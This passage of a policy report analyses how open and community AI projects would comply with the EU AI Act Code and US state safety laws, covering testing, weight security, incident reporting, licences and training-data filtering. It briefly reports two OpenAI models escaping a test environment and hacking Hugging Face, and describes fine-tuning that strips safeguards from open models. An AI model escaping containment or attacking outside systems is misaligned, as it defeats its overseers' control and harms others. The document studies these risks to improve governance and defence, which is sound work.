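Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, a report from a Brussels think tank, add that well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training when they fine-tune it, and that standard tests may miss the damage. They want developers to release weights in stages, as evidence of safety accumulates. The Code accepts staged access as a safeguard. A community project could use it too, but would have to tell its own contributors to wait for access.

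Testing also takes people and money. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days to test for most risks, with enough computing time for long and repeated tests. It also suggests that the testers have, for example, a relevant doctorate or three years' experience. A consortium of universities already has some people with these qualifications. A volunteer collective might find them, but it can't order them to finish before the release date.

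Hugging Face argued in *EU AI Act* (2025), its comment on an earlier draft of the Code, that small and open developers could not meet this duty. It accepted that testing for cyberattacks was feasible and that collaboration could reduce the cost. For the other three risks, it saw no scientific consensus on what a careful developer should test. A rich company could still produce something that looked relevant, but an open project that relied on published science would have no basis for choosing its tests. The final Code kept all four risks.

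The argument about cost still holds, but the argument about plausibility is much weaker now, especially for loss of control, which Hugging Face called "closer to a science-fiction scenario" than to a plausible hazard. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face's own systems, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Testing for loss of control may be difficult, but a project could no longer reasonably skip the tests on the grounds that the risk is fictional.

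Some results are also dangerous to publish. If a model gives useful advice on making a pathogen, the testers shouldn't post the transcript in an open chat channel. Yet the developer must send the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. A lab like Marin, which develops its models in public, would need a small private group for this work. This would change how it operates, although companies and governments already keep such results confidential.

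The Code also requires evaluators from outside the organisation, and open weights make this easier. Providers must give outside evaluators free access to the model, and publishing the weights is one accepted way to do this. Evaluators are also entitled to the version with the fewest safeguards, and a fully open project may already have published something close to it, such as the model before safety training.

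However, publishing doesn't remove the need for outside tests before release. The evaluators must not depend on the provider financially, operationally or for management. In a project with a thousand contributors, many of the obvious experts may have helped build the model or may work for a partner. The project should choose its evaluators early and keep them out of development. If a public call lasting 20 business days finds nobody qualified, the provider may proceed without outside evaluators, but must count their absence as extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. Small providers can ask the AI Office for help.

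Providers can also avoid outside evaluation through an exemption that suits open projects. A model is exempt if the provider can show that, for the risk in question, it's about as safe as an existing "safe reference model", or safer. The provider must know enough about the reference model to carry out a full risk assessment of it. A community project could do this with a fully open model, but hardly with a closed one. The new model also must not score higher than the reference model on relevant tests, apart from minor gains that don't add to the risk. The exemption would therefore be of little use to a project that had just built the world's most capable open model.

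### Guarding weights that will soon be public

A project that plans to publish its model's weights next month still has reason to guard them until then, because it can decide not to publish them. If tests show that the model would help someone build a weapon, the project can withhold the weights only if they haven't already leaked.

Samwald and colleagues sensibly end the security commitment once a model's weights are public. The commitment also doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. Most community models so far have been well behind the best open-weight models from companies, so the projects that made them would have no duties under this commitment, even if their models crossed the compute threshold. The chapter doesn't explain how to compare models that are good at different things.

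A project at the front of the open field would face demanding rules. It would have to:

- keep a register of every device that stores the weights
- encrypt the weights in storage and in transit
- limit the number of people with access, and run background checks on employees and contractors who have it
- restrict physical access to the computers

The Code describes an outside attacker as a team of about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. A national supercomputing centre might resist such a team, but a chat server whose moderators share a password could not. The rule on background checks doesn't mention volunteers, but a project that exempted them would leave an obvious security gap.

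Consortia can meet most of the duty to keep weights secret by holding the complete weights at one site and letting other partners send their code there. The duty breaks down when a project trains on volunteers' computers, because each participant usually holds a full copy. The Code allows alternative measures that achieve the same aim, but none will keep weights secret from the people whose machines are training them. Such a project would have to treat the model as public from the first day and assess its risks on that basis.

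Community projects are more likely to train a model this way, but a company that did so would have the same problem. The problem depends on how many separate parties hold the weights during training.

### Watching the users and withdrawing the model

The Code requires monitoring after release and doesn't exempt open-weight models. Özcan and colleagues read the Code as encouraging developers of these models to concentrate on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to users, because misuse is hard to monitor.

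Some of the suggested methods work without access to users' conversations. A project can collect reports, support independent research, run public tests, and search code repositories and forums for harmful uses. It can also ask companies that host the model to share information about abuse. Community projects may be better at this than companies, because they have many knowledgeable people who already spend time in those repositories and forums. They still need to assign someone to read the reports and other information they receive.

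In EU product law, withdrawing a product means stopping further supply, while recalling it means getting back what users already have. A project can withdraw an open model, at least from its own page, as the German nonprofit LAION did with an image dataset in 2023, but nobody can recall the copies that users have already downloaded.

If the risks are unacceptable, signatories to the Code must take appropriate measures, which can include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. The European Commission can also request those steps, according to its page *Article 93*. A provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with such a request can be fined, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. A project that promptly removed its own copy, asked others to do the same and warned users would have a strong argument that it hadn't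 been negligent about the copies beyond its reach. The Commission might reply that releasing the model at all was negligent.

Restricting the licence would be even less effective. New terms normally bind only people who download the model afterwards, and some users ignore them. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence forbade it.

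Shared governance can slow the takedown of a model, a smaller problem that is easier to solve. Several partners may have uploaded the weights, or the only person with the password may be away. A consensus rule could delay a takedown for days while hundreds of people download the model. A project could let any two of, say, five administrators hide the weights for a week, after which the wider membership decides whether to restore them. The same rule would have to cover partners' copies.

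Before requesting such measures, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and the Commission can make the provider's promises binding. The project's representative therefore needs authority to make promises on its behalf. If a coordinator agrees to remove a model and a partner university refuses, the coordinator has a binding commitment it can't fully keep.

### Volunteers who report a danger

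California's SB 53 protects only "covered employees", meaning employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a superior.

The California Legislature made this protection fairly strong in court. The employee has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished the employee anyway. The court can also award the employee's legal fees.

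SB 53's whistleblower protections don't cover volunteers. They may not cover a safety researcher employed by a partner university either, because the frontier developer may be the consortium's coordinator rather than the researcher's employer. California's general whistleblower law still protects employees whom SB 53 doesn't cover, but that law also concerns employment. Volunteers can still report critical incidents to the state, because the reporting system must accept reports from the public.

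EU law is much better suited to community projects. Article 4 of the 2019 whistleblower directive expressly covers volunteers and unpaid trainees, along with employees, contractors and board members. The AI Act applies the directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The directive also counts reputational harm and blacklisting as retaliation, which protects volunteers who have no salary to lose.

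The directive requires that the person learned of the problem in a "work-related context", in which they could suffer retaliation. A regular contributor who maintains the project's training code should qualify, but someone who joined the chat server last week under a pseudonym and saw a worrying message might not. Organisations with fewer than 50 workers generally don't have to set up an internal reporting channel, so even covered volunteers may have no obvious way to report a problem within the project.

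Samwald and colleagues use similarly broad wording. They count it as a sign of a healthy safety culture when a provider doesn't retaliate against "any person" who gives authorities information from work-related activities for the provider. A project could adopt that wording in its code of conduct and extend it to partners' staff. It should also define retaliation to include bans from the chat server, loss of access to code and removal from a paper's author list. It would also help to have someone outside the core group receive complaints, because in a small project they might otherwise go to the person they are about.

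### An invented incident

In this imaginary case, universities and volunteers trained a language model called Heron with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. A foundation with four employees and a $6 million yearly budget coordinates the work and publishes the weights. The foundation is therefore a frontier developer under the American laws, but not a large one, and is also Heron's provider in the EU.

At 10 p.m. on Friday 5 March 2027, a hospital technician writes in Heron's public support channel. A criminal set up a modified copy of Heron to attack one hospital, and the copy has since attacked others that the criminal never chose. A patient has died after the computers failed, and the copy is still running. The only person online is a volunteer moderator.

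If the clock starts when the moderator reads the message, the deadlines are as follows:

| Deadline | What is due |
|---|---|
| Saturday 6 March, 10 p.m. | In all three American states, an urgent report, because lives are in danger (24 hours) |
| Sunday 7 March | A first report under the EU Code, if the attack has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure (2 days) |
| Monday 8 March, 10 p.m. | Incident reports to New York and Illinois (72 hours) |
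| Wednesday 10 March | A first report under the EU Code on a serious cybersecurity breach (5 days) |
| Monday 15 March | A first report under the EU Code on a death (10 days) |
| Saturday 20 March | An incident report to California's Office of Emergency Services (15 days) |

The EU deadlines bind Heron's foundation only if it has signed the Code. Otherwise it must report without undue delay, and the Commission would probably use the same deadlines to judge whether it had done so.

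The deadline may not start when the moderator learns of the incident. California's deadline runs from "discovering" the incident, and the Code's runs from becoming aware that the model was involved. A company normally counts as knowing what its employees learn on the job. A court might treat a moderator the same way if the foundation had asked them to handle reports, but would be less likely to do so for a volunteer who happened to be online. The foundation would be unwise to rely on a later start, because if the deadline did run from when the moderator knew, the urgent one would have passed before its office opened on Monday.

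California also might not count this as a critical safety incident. The weights are public, so the incident can't qualify as theft of the weights. A catastrophic risk under the law involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and Heron's attack may have fallen far short of that. The best fit is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". The foundation could argue that the criminal lost control, not the developer, or that a modified copy is no longer its model. But the definition doesn't specify whose control matters, and because a patient died, the foundation should report the incident before disputing whether the law covers it.

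A response would need several people with authority to act:

- **The moderator** must be able to move the conversation somewhere private, save the messages and wake somebody up.
- **An engineer on call** must check whether the attacking model really is Heron, perhaps by comparing a recovered copy with the published weights.
- **The foundation's director, or a deputy,** must be able to call the police and file reports without a vote.
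- **Two account administrators** must be able to hide the official weights and ask Hugging Face about modified copies.
- **A contact at each partner university** must be able to take down its copy.

None of these roles requires a large company. A phone list, a weekend rota and a page of written permissions would cover most of them. If the project has none of these, the moderator may spend Saturday trying to find out who is in charge.

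The first reports are manageable. California's form requires only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short, plain description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. The moderator or the technician could also report as a member of the public, although that might not satisfy the foundation's own duty. The EU report is longer, but the foundation could note which facts it doesn't yet have. It would then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

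Open weights make the final report hard to complete, because it must explain the root cause, including the inputs that led the model to act and any safeguards that failed. When OpenAI's models escaped in July 2026, they started in the company's own test environment, where OpenAI could look for evidence. Heron's foundation has no record of what the criminal typed, so it would depend on the hospitals and the police. Meta would too if the model were Llama.

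The foundation is too small to face a civil penalty in any of the three American states, even if it missed every deadline, but the EU could fine it.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them, besides imposing fines. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, notes that refusing a request for information can itself lead to a fine. A loosely organised project might ignore such a request without anyone having decided to.

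The European Commission's page *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Relative to income, this maximum is largest for small organisations, because it is €15 million for every provider with a turnover below €500 million. A foundation with a yearly budget of €2 million could in theory be fined more than seven years of its income, while a company with €10 billion in sales could be fined at most 3% of one year's.

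Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement*, a guide from a compliance vendor, explains that the AI Act's general penalties cap fines for small firms at the lower of a fixed sum and a percentage of turnover, rather than the higher. A small firm with no turnover would therefore face a maximum fine of zero. Fines for general-purpose models come under a separate article, and the relief for small firms doesn't seem to apply there.

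Fines must be proportionate, so a small research nonprofit is unlikely to face anything near the maximum. A fine would also be self-defeating if it bankrupted the only organisation able to warn users or publish a corrected model. Binding commitments would usually achieve more than a fine. The Commission might reasonably be harsher with a foundation that a rich company had set up to avoid liability.

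The AI Accountability Lab has reported an AI Office investigation into training-data summaries, which is the clearest sign so far of enforcement that could reach open projects. The Commission has limited capacity to address systemic risk. Stan reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Commission's powers began, and the largest companies will probably take up most of their time. But open models are the easiest to inspect, because evaluators can download them without asking for access.

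## How did BigScience and BigCode govern their own models?

BigScience and BigCode wrote their own rules before any AI safety law applied to them. BigScience released BLOOM in July 2022 and BigCode released StarCoder in May 2023, more than two years before the AI Act's duties for model providers began. Both projects took unusual care over training data and used licences that forbid harmful uses. But neither seems to have tested its model for dangerous capabilities, and BigScience left nobody formally in charge of BLOOM. Restricting how people may use a model, as both projects' licences do, can also disqualify it from the AI Act's open-source exemption.

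### How BigScience made decisions

BigScience started with 10 working groups and ended with 30, on subjects ranging from engineering to law. Chairs ran the groups and held a joint call every two weeks. According to Akiki and colleagues, a group could go ahead once it had addressed the concerns of people who were directly affected by a decision or had relevant expertise. This was easier than getting a thousand people to agree, but it still took time, and the project had a fixed slot on a supercomputer. When a deadline came too close, Hugging Face often put its own resources into the problem. Akiki and colleagues, three of whom worked at Hugging Face, think it "far from certain" that the project would have achieved as much without that help.

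Participants who answered a closing survey mostly wanted more steering, more funding and the chance to join earlier. Only 24 people replied, so the survey doesn't show what the wider membership thought.

BigScience members also wrote an ethical charter, which emphasised inclusivity, openness and responsibility. They debated it in fortnightly meetings and written comments, then adopted the final version through a questionnaire. The questionnaire reached people who had no time for the debates, but gave them less chance to argue over individual points. The drafters deliberately gave all the values equal weight. That probably made the charter easier to agree on, but it gave little guidance when openness and responsibility conflicted, as they did over BLOOM's release.

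BigScience considered becoming a legal entity but decided against it, partly because setting one up would have taken too long. Staying informal let company employees join without seeking formal approval through their managers, but it also left the project unable to pay contributors or cover costs such as licensing fees.

### BigScience's data plan and the release of BLOOM

BigScience's most ambitious plan was for an international organisation to look after training data. People and institutions that owned data would sign agreements with the hosts storing it, specifying what it could be used for. The project hadn't fully set this up when training began. The groups should have settled data governance before looking for sources, but they had to do both at once because of the supercomputer's schedule.

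Members did carry out parts of the plan, according to *BLOOM*:

- They asked some owners for permission, including the newspaper *Le Monde* and Ai2, which managed a collection of scientific papers.
- They kept the sources separate until late in the processing, so that they could treat each one according to its own terms.
- They published 223 of the 498 datasets and held back the rest because of licences, privacy risks or agreements with the owners. Researchers could apply to help study the full collection.
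- They let any three fluent speakers add a language, provided the speakers agreed to choose its sources and guide its processing.

BigScience's privacy work was less thorough. It searched for personal information, such as social security numbers, only in OSCAR, a collection of web text that made up 38% of the data and that it considered the riskiest part. It removed anything that matched certain patterns, even though some matches were false alarms. It describes no such cleaning for the other 62%.

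BigScience planned from the start to release BLOOM publicly, so its members mainly had to decide the terms of release. They let anyone download the model under a licence with 13 restrictions on its use, which they based on the project's ethical charter and on the intended uses and limitations in BLOOM's model card. The licence is dated 19 May 2022, eight days before the closing workshop, so most of the organised work had ended before the model became publicly available in July.

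### Who had the last word at BigCode

BigCode's organisers wrote down how disagreements would be settled. If members couldn't agree, the question went to the head of their working group, and then to a steering committee that could break ties "as a last resort". Hughes and colleagues add that the committee managed research strategy and had to approve new working groups. The committee was led jointly by an employee of ServiceNow and an employee of Hugging Face, and the original core team came entirely from those two companies. The governance card has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between the two leaders, so their employers would presumably have had to resolve it.

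The companies made some important choices before most volunteers arrived, though volunteers could still shape much of the technical work. ServiceNow spent several months collecting code before the project launched in September 2022. The companies had also chosen the type of licence. BigCode's *How we manage IP* required a use-restricted licence for every model from the project, and the membership form mentioned this too. BigCode's members had less say over their licence than BigScience's members did, but they knew the terms when they joined.

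### How programmers could opt out

BigCode trained StarCoder on The Stack, a collection of public code from GitHub. It kept only code that its owners had released under permissive licences, but still let them withdraw it. In November 2022 it released "Am I in The Stack", a tool that shows programmers which of their repositories are in the collection. Programmers could request removal in two clicks, and BigCode automatically checked that the request came from the matching GitHub account. It planned to publish a cleaned version every three months, and people who downloaded The Stack had to agree to keep their copies up to date.

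Only 44 people had opted out when BigCode prepared StarCoder's training data. The Stack was already popular, with 50,200 downloads by 3 May 2023.

The low number of opt-outs, 44, is weak evidence that everybody else consented, because many of the people whose code BigCode used had probably never heard of the tool. BigCode's members discussed the matter with 50 people in interviews and workshops, and none of the interviewees wanted to opt out. But the participants came from a research institute, an open-data event and a Mozilla festival, where people are probably friendlier to sharing than the average programmer. Some of those who did opt out said BigCode should have asked permission first, or that using their code without payment was unfair.

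Opting out also had practical limits. If somebody had copied a developer's code into another repository, the copy could stay in The Stack. A request that arrived after training couldn't remove anything from the finished model.

### What a 90% score for finding personal data means

Public code often contains private information that its authors forgot to remove. BigCode looked for names, email addresses, IP addresses, passwords and keys (codes that give a program access to an account). It paid 1,399 crowd workers in 35 countries a total of $39,000, or about $28 each, to mark these items in 12,000 samples of code. BigCode then used 22,950 labelled items to train a detection model, and used the model to mask private information in StarCoder's training data.

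The detection model achieved an F1 score of 90%. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged items that really are private, with recall, the share of private items that the model finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If precision and recall are both 90%, the model misses one private item in ten, and one in ten of its flags is a false alarm. But precision of 98% and recall of 83% would also give an F1 of about 90%, and the model would then miss one item in six. Recall matters more for privacy, because a missed password stays in the training data.

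Hughes and colleagues don't give either figure separately or break the score down by type of information. They do report that the model beat pattern matching, the method BigScience had used, especially at finding secret keys. The score also depends on the crowd workers' labels, so the detection model wouldn't lose points for missing a password that the workers had overlooked.

### How use-restricted licences work

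Common open-source licences, such as MIT and Apache, let people use software for any purpose. A use-restricted licence grants similar freedoms but lists forbidden uses. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) promoted the idea as a way to make responsible use "legally enforceable". For *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) interviewed four people who had released AI projects under such licences. They found that the idea appealed to developers who wanted to share their work but worried about misuse.

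The restrictions are meant to apply to each new user of the model. Under BigCode's licence, anyone who shares StarCoder must impose the same restrictions, or similar ones that serve the same purpose. This also applies to anyone who offers StarCoder through a website or shares a model they trained on its output. BLOOM's licence also requires users to make their own users comply.

Normally only the licensor, or perhaps someone who owns rights in the model, could sue over a breach, because a person harmed by the misuse isn't a party to the licence. For BLOOM, BigScience (2022) names the licensor as "the participants of BigScience", an informal group with more than a thousand registered members. BigCode's licence refers to the rights owners or an entity they authorise, which in practice probably means the two companies. In its advice on a later version of its licence, BigScience tells people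 who think a restricted use would be harmless to contact the licensor, but it's hard to see whom a BLOOM user should contact.

The licensor would also have to show that the licence binds the user. It could argue that someone who breaks the conditions has no permission to copy the model, but it's unsettled whether copyright protects weights, since a computer calculates them. It could also sue for breach of contract, but only against someone who had accepted the terms, and a person who downloaded an unofficial copy without the licence attached might not have.

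BigCode's licence is somewhat stronger than BLOOM's. Unlike BLOOM's, it expressly makes permission to use the model conditional on obeying the restrictions, and it doesn't call the copyright permission "irrevocable". Neither licence expressly ends a user's permission for misuse, though both end at least part of it if the user files certain patent lawsuits. Both reserve the licensor's right to block misuse remotely, but the licensor can't do this once someone has the weights on their own computer.

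*Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023), a critique of BigScience's later licence, questions whether the drafters mainly wanted to express ethical concern or to take action against unethical uses. The record so far suggests the former. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) reports that no court had tested clauses restricting use by May 2025 and that tools for detecting breaches were "severely lacking". Licensors may have sent private warnings, however. The restrictions may also deter companies whose lawyers read licences, though they would probably not stop criminals.

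### Would StarCoder's licence qualify for the open-source exemption?

This question matters for models that people still use. StarCoderBase was just under the AI Act's usual threshold of 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models. BigCode's largest StarCoder 2 model, described in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), has 15 billion parameters and was trained on more than 4 trillion tokens, which takes at least 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP. If it counts as a general-purpose model and its release was commercial, its provider has until August 2027 to comply with the Act, and the provider's obligations depend partly on the licence.

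Paragraphs 78 to 84 of the European Commission's guidelines explain what a licence must meet to qualify for the exemption. Under paragraph 80, a licence can require users to credit the makers and to apply comparable terms if they pass the model on, but it can place almost no other restrictions on use.

Paragraph 84 is more lenient and allows "specific, safety-oriented terms" for uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. These terms must be proportionate to the risk and use objective, non-discriminatory criteria. The licence as a whole must still generally permit use for any purpose.

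The Commission hasn't included an example of an acceptable restriction, so the results below for BigCode's 14 restrictions are predictions.

| Clause | Forbidden use | Would paragraph 84 allow the restriction? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Breaking any applicable law | Probably not. It covers all laws, including those unrelated to safety. |
| (b) | Exploiting or harming minors | Yes |
| (c) | Making malware or other content to harm electronic systems | Yes, though it has no clear exception for security research. |
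| (d) | Spreading false information to harm others | Perhaps. The licence counts any financial or reputational loss as harm. |
| (e) | Spreading personal information to harm others | Probably |
| (f) | Publishing output without disclosing that a machine generated it | Probably not. It covers harmless output too. |
| (g) | Intentionally defaming, disparaging or harassing others | Perhaps. "Disparage" could cover a harsh but fair review. |
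| (h) | Impersonating people to deceive | Probably |
| (i) | Fully automating decisions that affect legal rights or create obligations, without disclosing it | Perhaps. It protects people's rights but also covers routine contracts. |
| (j) | Discriminating against or harming people because of their behaviour or personality | Probably. It resembles the AI Act's ban on social scoring. |
| (k) | Exploiting vulnerable groups to distort their behaviour harmfully | Yes. It resembles another practice that the AI Act bans. |
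| (l) | Discriminating on legally protected grounds | Yes |
| (m) | Giving medical advice as a substitute for a professional's | Perhaps. The risk is real, but there is no exception for approved tools. |
| (n) | Fully automating decisions in justice, policing, immigration or asylum | Yes. It is limited to specific areas where mistakes are serious. |

Clause (f) is the biggest problem, especially for a model that writes code. The licence expressly includes code in the information that users must label. A programmer who posts a harmless StarCoder function on GitHub without a label therefore breaks the licence, which seems disproportionate.

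BLOOM's version was even broader because it applied "in any context", public or private. When yjernite invited comments on behalf of BigScience in *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, one researcher objected that the clause affected the whole field of linguistic steganography, which studies how to hide messages in ordinary-looking text. Labeling the text as machine-generated would make it look less ordinary. BigCode's version applies only to public contexts, so it exempts private experiments but not published code.

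Clause (a) forbids using the model to break the law, even when the law is unjust. A journalist who used StarCoder to build a website that their government had banned would be breaking the licence. The Commission might overlook the clause because it forbids nothing that is otherwise legal, but it isn't a specific safety measure.

The rule that users must pass the restrictions on should be acceptable if the restrictions themselves are, because paragraph 80 lets a licensor require comparable terms. The licence also requires people who share a modified model to provide documentation at least as good as the original's. The Commission doesn't list that as an acceptable condition, but it seems unlikely to refuse the exemption over that alone.

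The Commission doesn't specify whether one excessive restriction disqualifies a whole licence. One probably does, since the right to use the model must be general. On that reading, BigCode's licence doesn't qualify as written, and BLOOM's probably wouldn't either.

BigCode could fix most of this by deleting clause (a) and limiting clause (f) to output published to deceive. It could also add exceptions to clause (m). One clause that McDuff and colleagues collected in 2024 has such an exception, allowing medical uses if the system is accredited or a medical professional oversees it. BigCode would also have to lift the old restrictions for people who already have copies.

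Losing the exemption would be manageable for Hugging Face or ServiceNow, but a bigger burden for a small nonprofit that adopted the same licence.

### Why some projects moved to permissive licences

Use-restricted licences spread quickly at first. In January 2024, McDuff and colleagues found RAIL licences, the family that includes BLOOM's and StarCoder's, on 41,700 model repositories at Hugging Face, or 24.0% of those with a licence. Image generators were the most common type of model under these licences, because Stable Diffusion used one and people who modified it had to keep the restrictions.

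By May 2025 the share had fallen to 12.1%, compared with 61.5% for open-source licences. McDuff and colleagues describe adoption as still growing, which is true in absolute numbers. About 650,000 repositories had licences by then, so 12.1% is roughly 79,000, nearly twice the earlier number. But permissive licences grew much faster. The two studies may have defined the category slightly differently, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

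Some well-known projects switched between use-restricted and permissive licences, in both directions. Ai2 first released Dolma, the dataset behind its OLMo models, under a use-restricted licence, then moved it to a permissive one. McDuff and colleagues report that this enabled Ai2 to release OLMo under the Apache licence. DeepSeek put use restrictions on its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT licence. The makers of Stable Diffusion switched to an open-source licence, then went back to use restrictions.

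McDuff and colleagues think model providers are wary of clauses that nobody has standardised or tested in court. Restrictions also make it harder to combine projects. A developer who uses several models or datasets may have to follow the strictest licence among them, and some combinations with GPL software may not be allowed. Many open-source programmers also object to restrictions on principle, because they consider the freedom to use software for any purpose essential.

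Ai2 and DeepSeek switched to permissive licences before the Commission published its guidelines in July 2025, but the guidelines give later projects another reason to choose one. Use restrictions are so hard to enforce that dropping them probably reduces safety only a little.

### How their practices compare with company duties

Both projects did more on training data than the AI Act would have required. The Act requires a summary, but BigCode published the dataset itself, along with a tool for checking whether StarCoder had copied its output from somebody's code. Stanford CRFM's transparency report *BigCode/HuggingFace/ServiceNow* (2024) lists 783 gigabytes of code plus smaller amounts of other material, about 250 billion tokens in total. The EU's form requires only a broad range for the amount of data.

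Like a company's safety framework, the charter, governance card and licences of BigScience and BigCode state the projects' values, who makes decisions and what users may not do. But none of them seems to set a level of risk at which the project would stop training or withhold the model. This gap is important because both projects set out to release a model.

Testing for dangerous capabilities is the clearest omission. *BLOOM* outlines tests of language understanding, translation, summarising and writing code, but none of whether the model could help with weapons or cyberattacks. Hughes and colleagues name malware as a risk of code models, and the licence forbids using the model to generate it, yet they report no test of how well StarCoder could write it. The projects broke no rule by leaving this out, and BLOOM was not an obvious danger, since it sometimes answered in the wrong language when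 asked for a translation without an example. A project that used the same methods today with a much stronger model would be taking a far bigger risk.

The projects also made different arrangements for the future. After BigScience's closing workshop, some members finished their remaining work and others moved on to new projects, including BigCode. Hugging Face still hosts BLOOM and could respond to a complaint, but BigScience's informal structure didn't oblige anyone to do so.

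BigCode planned further ahead, at least for its data. If it could no longer maintain The Stack, it would stop distributing the dataset in its current form and tighten the terms of use. Hughes and colleagues describe no such plan for StarCoder's weights. If BigCode closed, someone who discovered a dangerous use of the model would have to rely on one of the two companies to answer their email.

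## What have open projects done to make the models themselves safer?

Community and nonprofit projects have produced some of the best public research on safeguards that survive the release of a model's weights. In 2025 EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute showed that if a model is trained without text about dangerous biology, it is hard to add that knowledge through later training. Ai2 trains its OLMo models to refuse harmful requests and publishes the scores. But few projects are known to have tested whether a finished model could help someone do serious harm, and most biology models have no documented safeguards. When the nonprofit LAION withdrew a huge image dataset in 2023, it found that it had no way to correct the copies other people held, though it could correct its own.

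### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Filters around a chatbot and training to refuse give little protection once people have the weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Even the methods designed to resist retraining gave way within several hundred steps when other researchers attacked them. (A step is one adjustment of the weights, made after the model has processed a batch of examples.)

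O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried leaving the dangerous knowledge out from the start. Their filter works in two stages:

1. **A word list.** A language model picked out key terms from 24,453 documents on biology that could be misused. A simple program then searched every training document for those terms. About 92% of the documents in the main training set contained too few of them to need a second look.
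2. **A classifier.** A small model, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, read the flagged ones and estimated whether each really contained hazardous material.

The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed everything the word list had flagged, about 8% of the main training documents and 9% of those used in a shorter final phase. A milder version used the classifier in the final phase, where it cleared nearly half of the flagged documents, so the word list alone evidently removes a lot of harmless science. The full run took only a day and a half on 80 GPUs, and the classifier used less than 1% of the compute needed to train a model.

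The team then trained several models from scratch, with and without the filter. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and the same architecture as one of EleutherAI's Pythia models, and was trained on 550 billion tokens of text. Training each one took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a quarter of the AI Act's usual threshold for a general-purpose model.

Measuring what the models had not learned was difficult. The standard test, WMDP, asks multiple-choice questions on subjects that are close to weapons development but fairly harmless. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on its biology section, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also built a harder version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

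On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but slightly higher than models protected by circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. The filter did not noticeably reduce common sense, reading comprehension or general knowledge outside biology.

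The biggest difference was in how well the models resisted attempts to put the knowledge back. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of biology text, more than ten times as much as the best protections added after training. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly weakened circuit breaking but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. This matters a great deal for a community model, because most people who fine-tune one have innocent reasons and may not realise they are weakening its safeguards.

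### How much protection the filter gives

Ten thousand steps is a lot compared with earlier methods, but the retraining took only about 17 hours on two GPUs. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material would be harder to get than computing time, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. That cost may deter an amateur more than a well-funded group. Casper and colleagues, in a paper whose lead authors also led the filtering study, consider it unclear how much of an obstacle the data would be.

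A filtered model can still use information it is given. The team wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when they could read the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking helped with this problem, so it complements filtering. But no combination of defences worked when the testers both retrained the model and supplied the text. Filtering is therefore only a partial defence for an open model connected to a search engine.

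The method also seems to work better on facts than on behaviour. When other researchers filtered toxic text out of training data, their models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that models learn precise scientific knowledge from a small share of documents, but can learn rudeness or a willingness to help criminals from almost any part of the data. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the results so far. If it is right, Apertus's filter for toxic text probably gives less lasting protection than a filter for hazardous biology would.

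The team also trained some models on deliberately false biology, hoping to make the hazardous knowledge harder to restore. This added little protection and often raised the models' scores on the test of that knowledge, possibly because the models learned enough about the subject from the false documents to guess better.

It's still uncertain how well any of this would work on a large, capable model. The test models were weak for their size and had no chat training, and Casper and colleagues cite a case in which filtering did little for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. Later research is broadly encouraging. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical knowledge and also actively suppressed it during pre-training. Restoring that knowledge to a one-billion-parameter model took over 20 times as much text as after filtering alone. Both researchers are at EPFL, one of the universities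 behind Apertus, so the method could plausibly reach a public model. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026), however, argues that missing information may not fully explain the resistance that the 2025 study measured. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) ranks filtering among the most durable defences available but recommends combining it with other layers.

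EleutherAI published the models, the code and the training data, but had to compromise on openness by withholding the documents that the filter had removed. It also had considerable help from the company CoreWeave, which donated GPUs, and from a researcher at the government institute, who led the attacks on the models. Tan and colleagues argue that safety work needs sustained investment, which volunteer communities and poorly funded organisations can't reliably provide. Deep Ignorance is consistent with that, since the nonprofit that carried it out had staff and a government partner.

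### How Ai2 trains and tests OLMo

Ai2 has applied safety training to models that people use. It released Olmo 3 in late 2025 and version 3.1 that December. Ai2 announced no newer flagship language model between August and November 2026.

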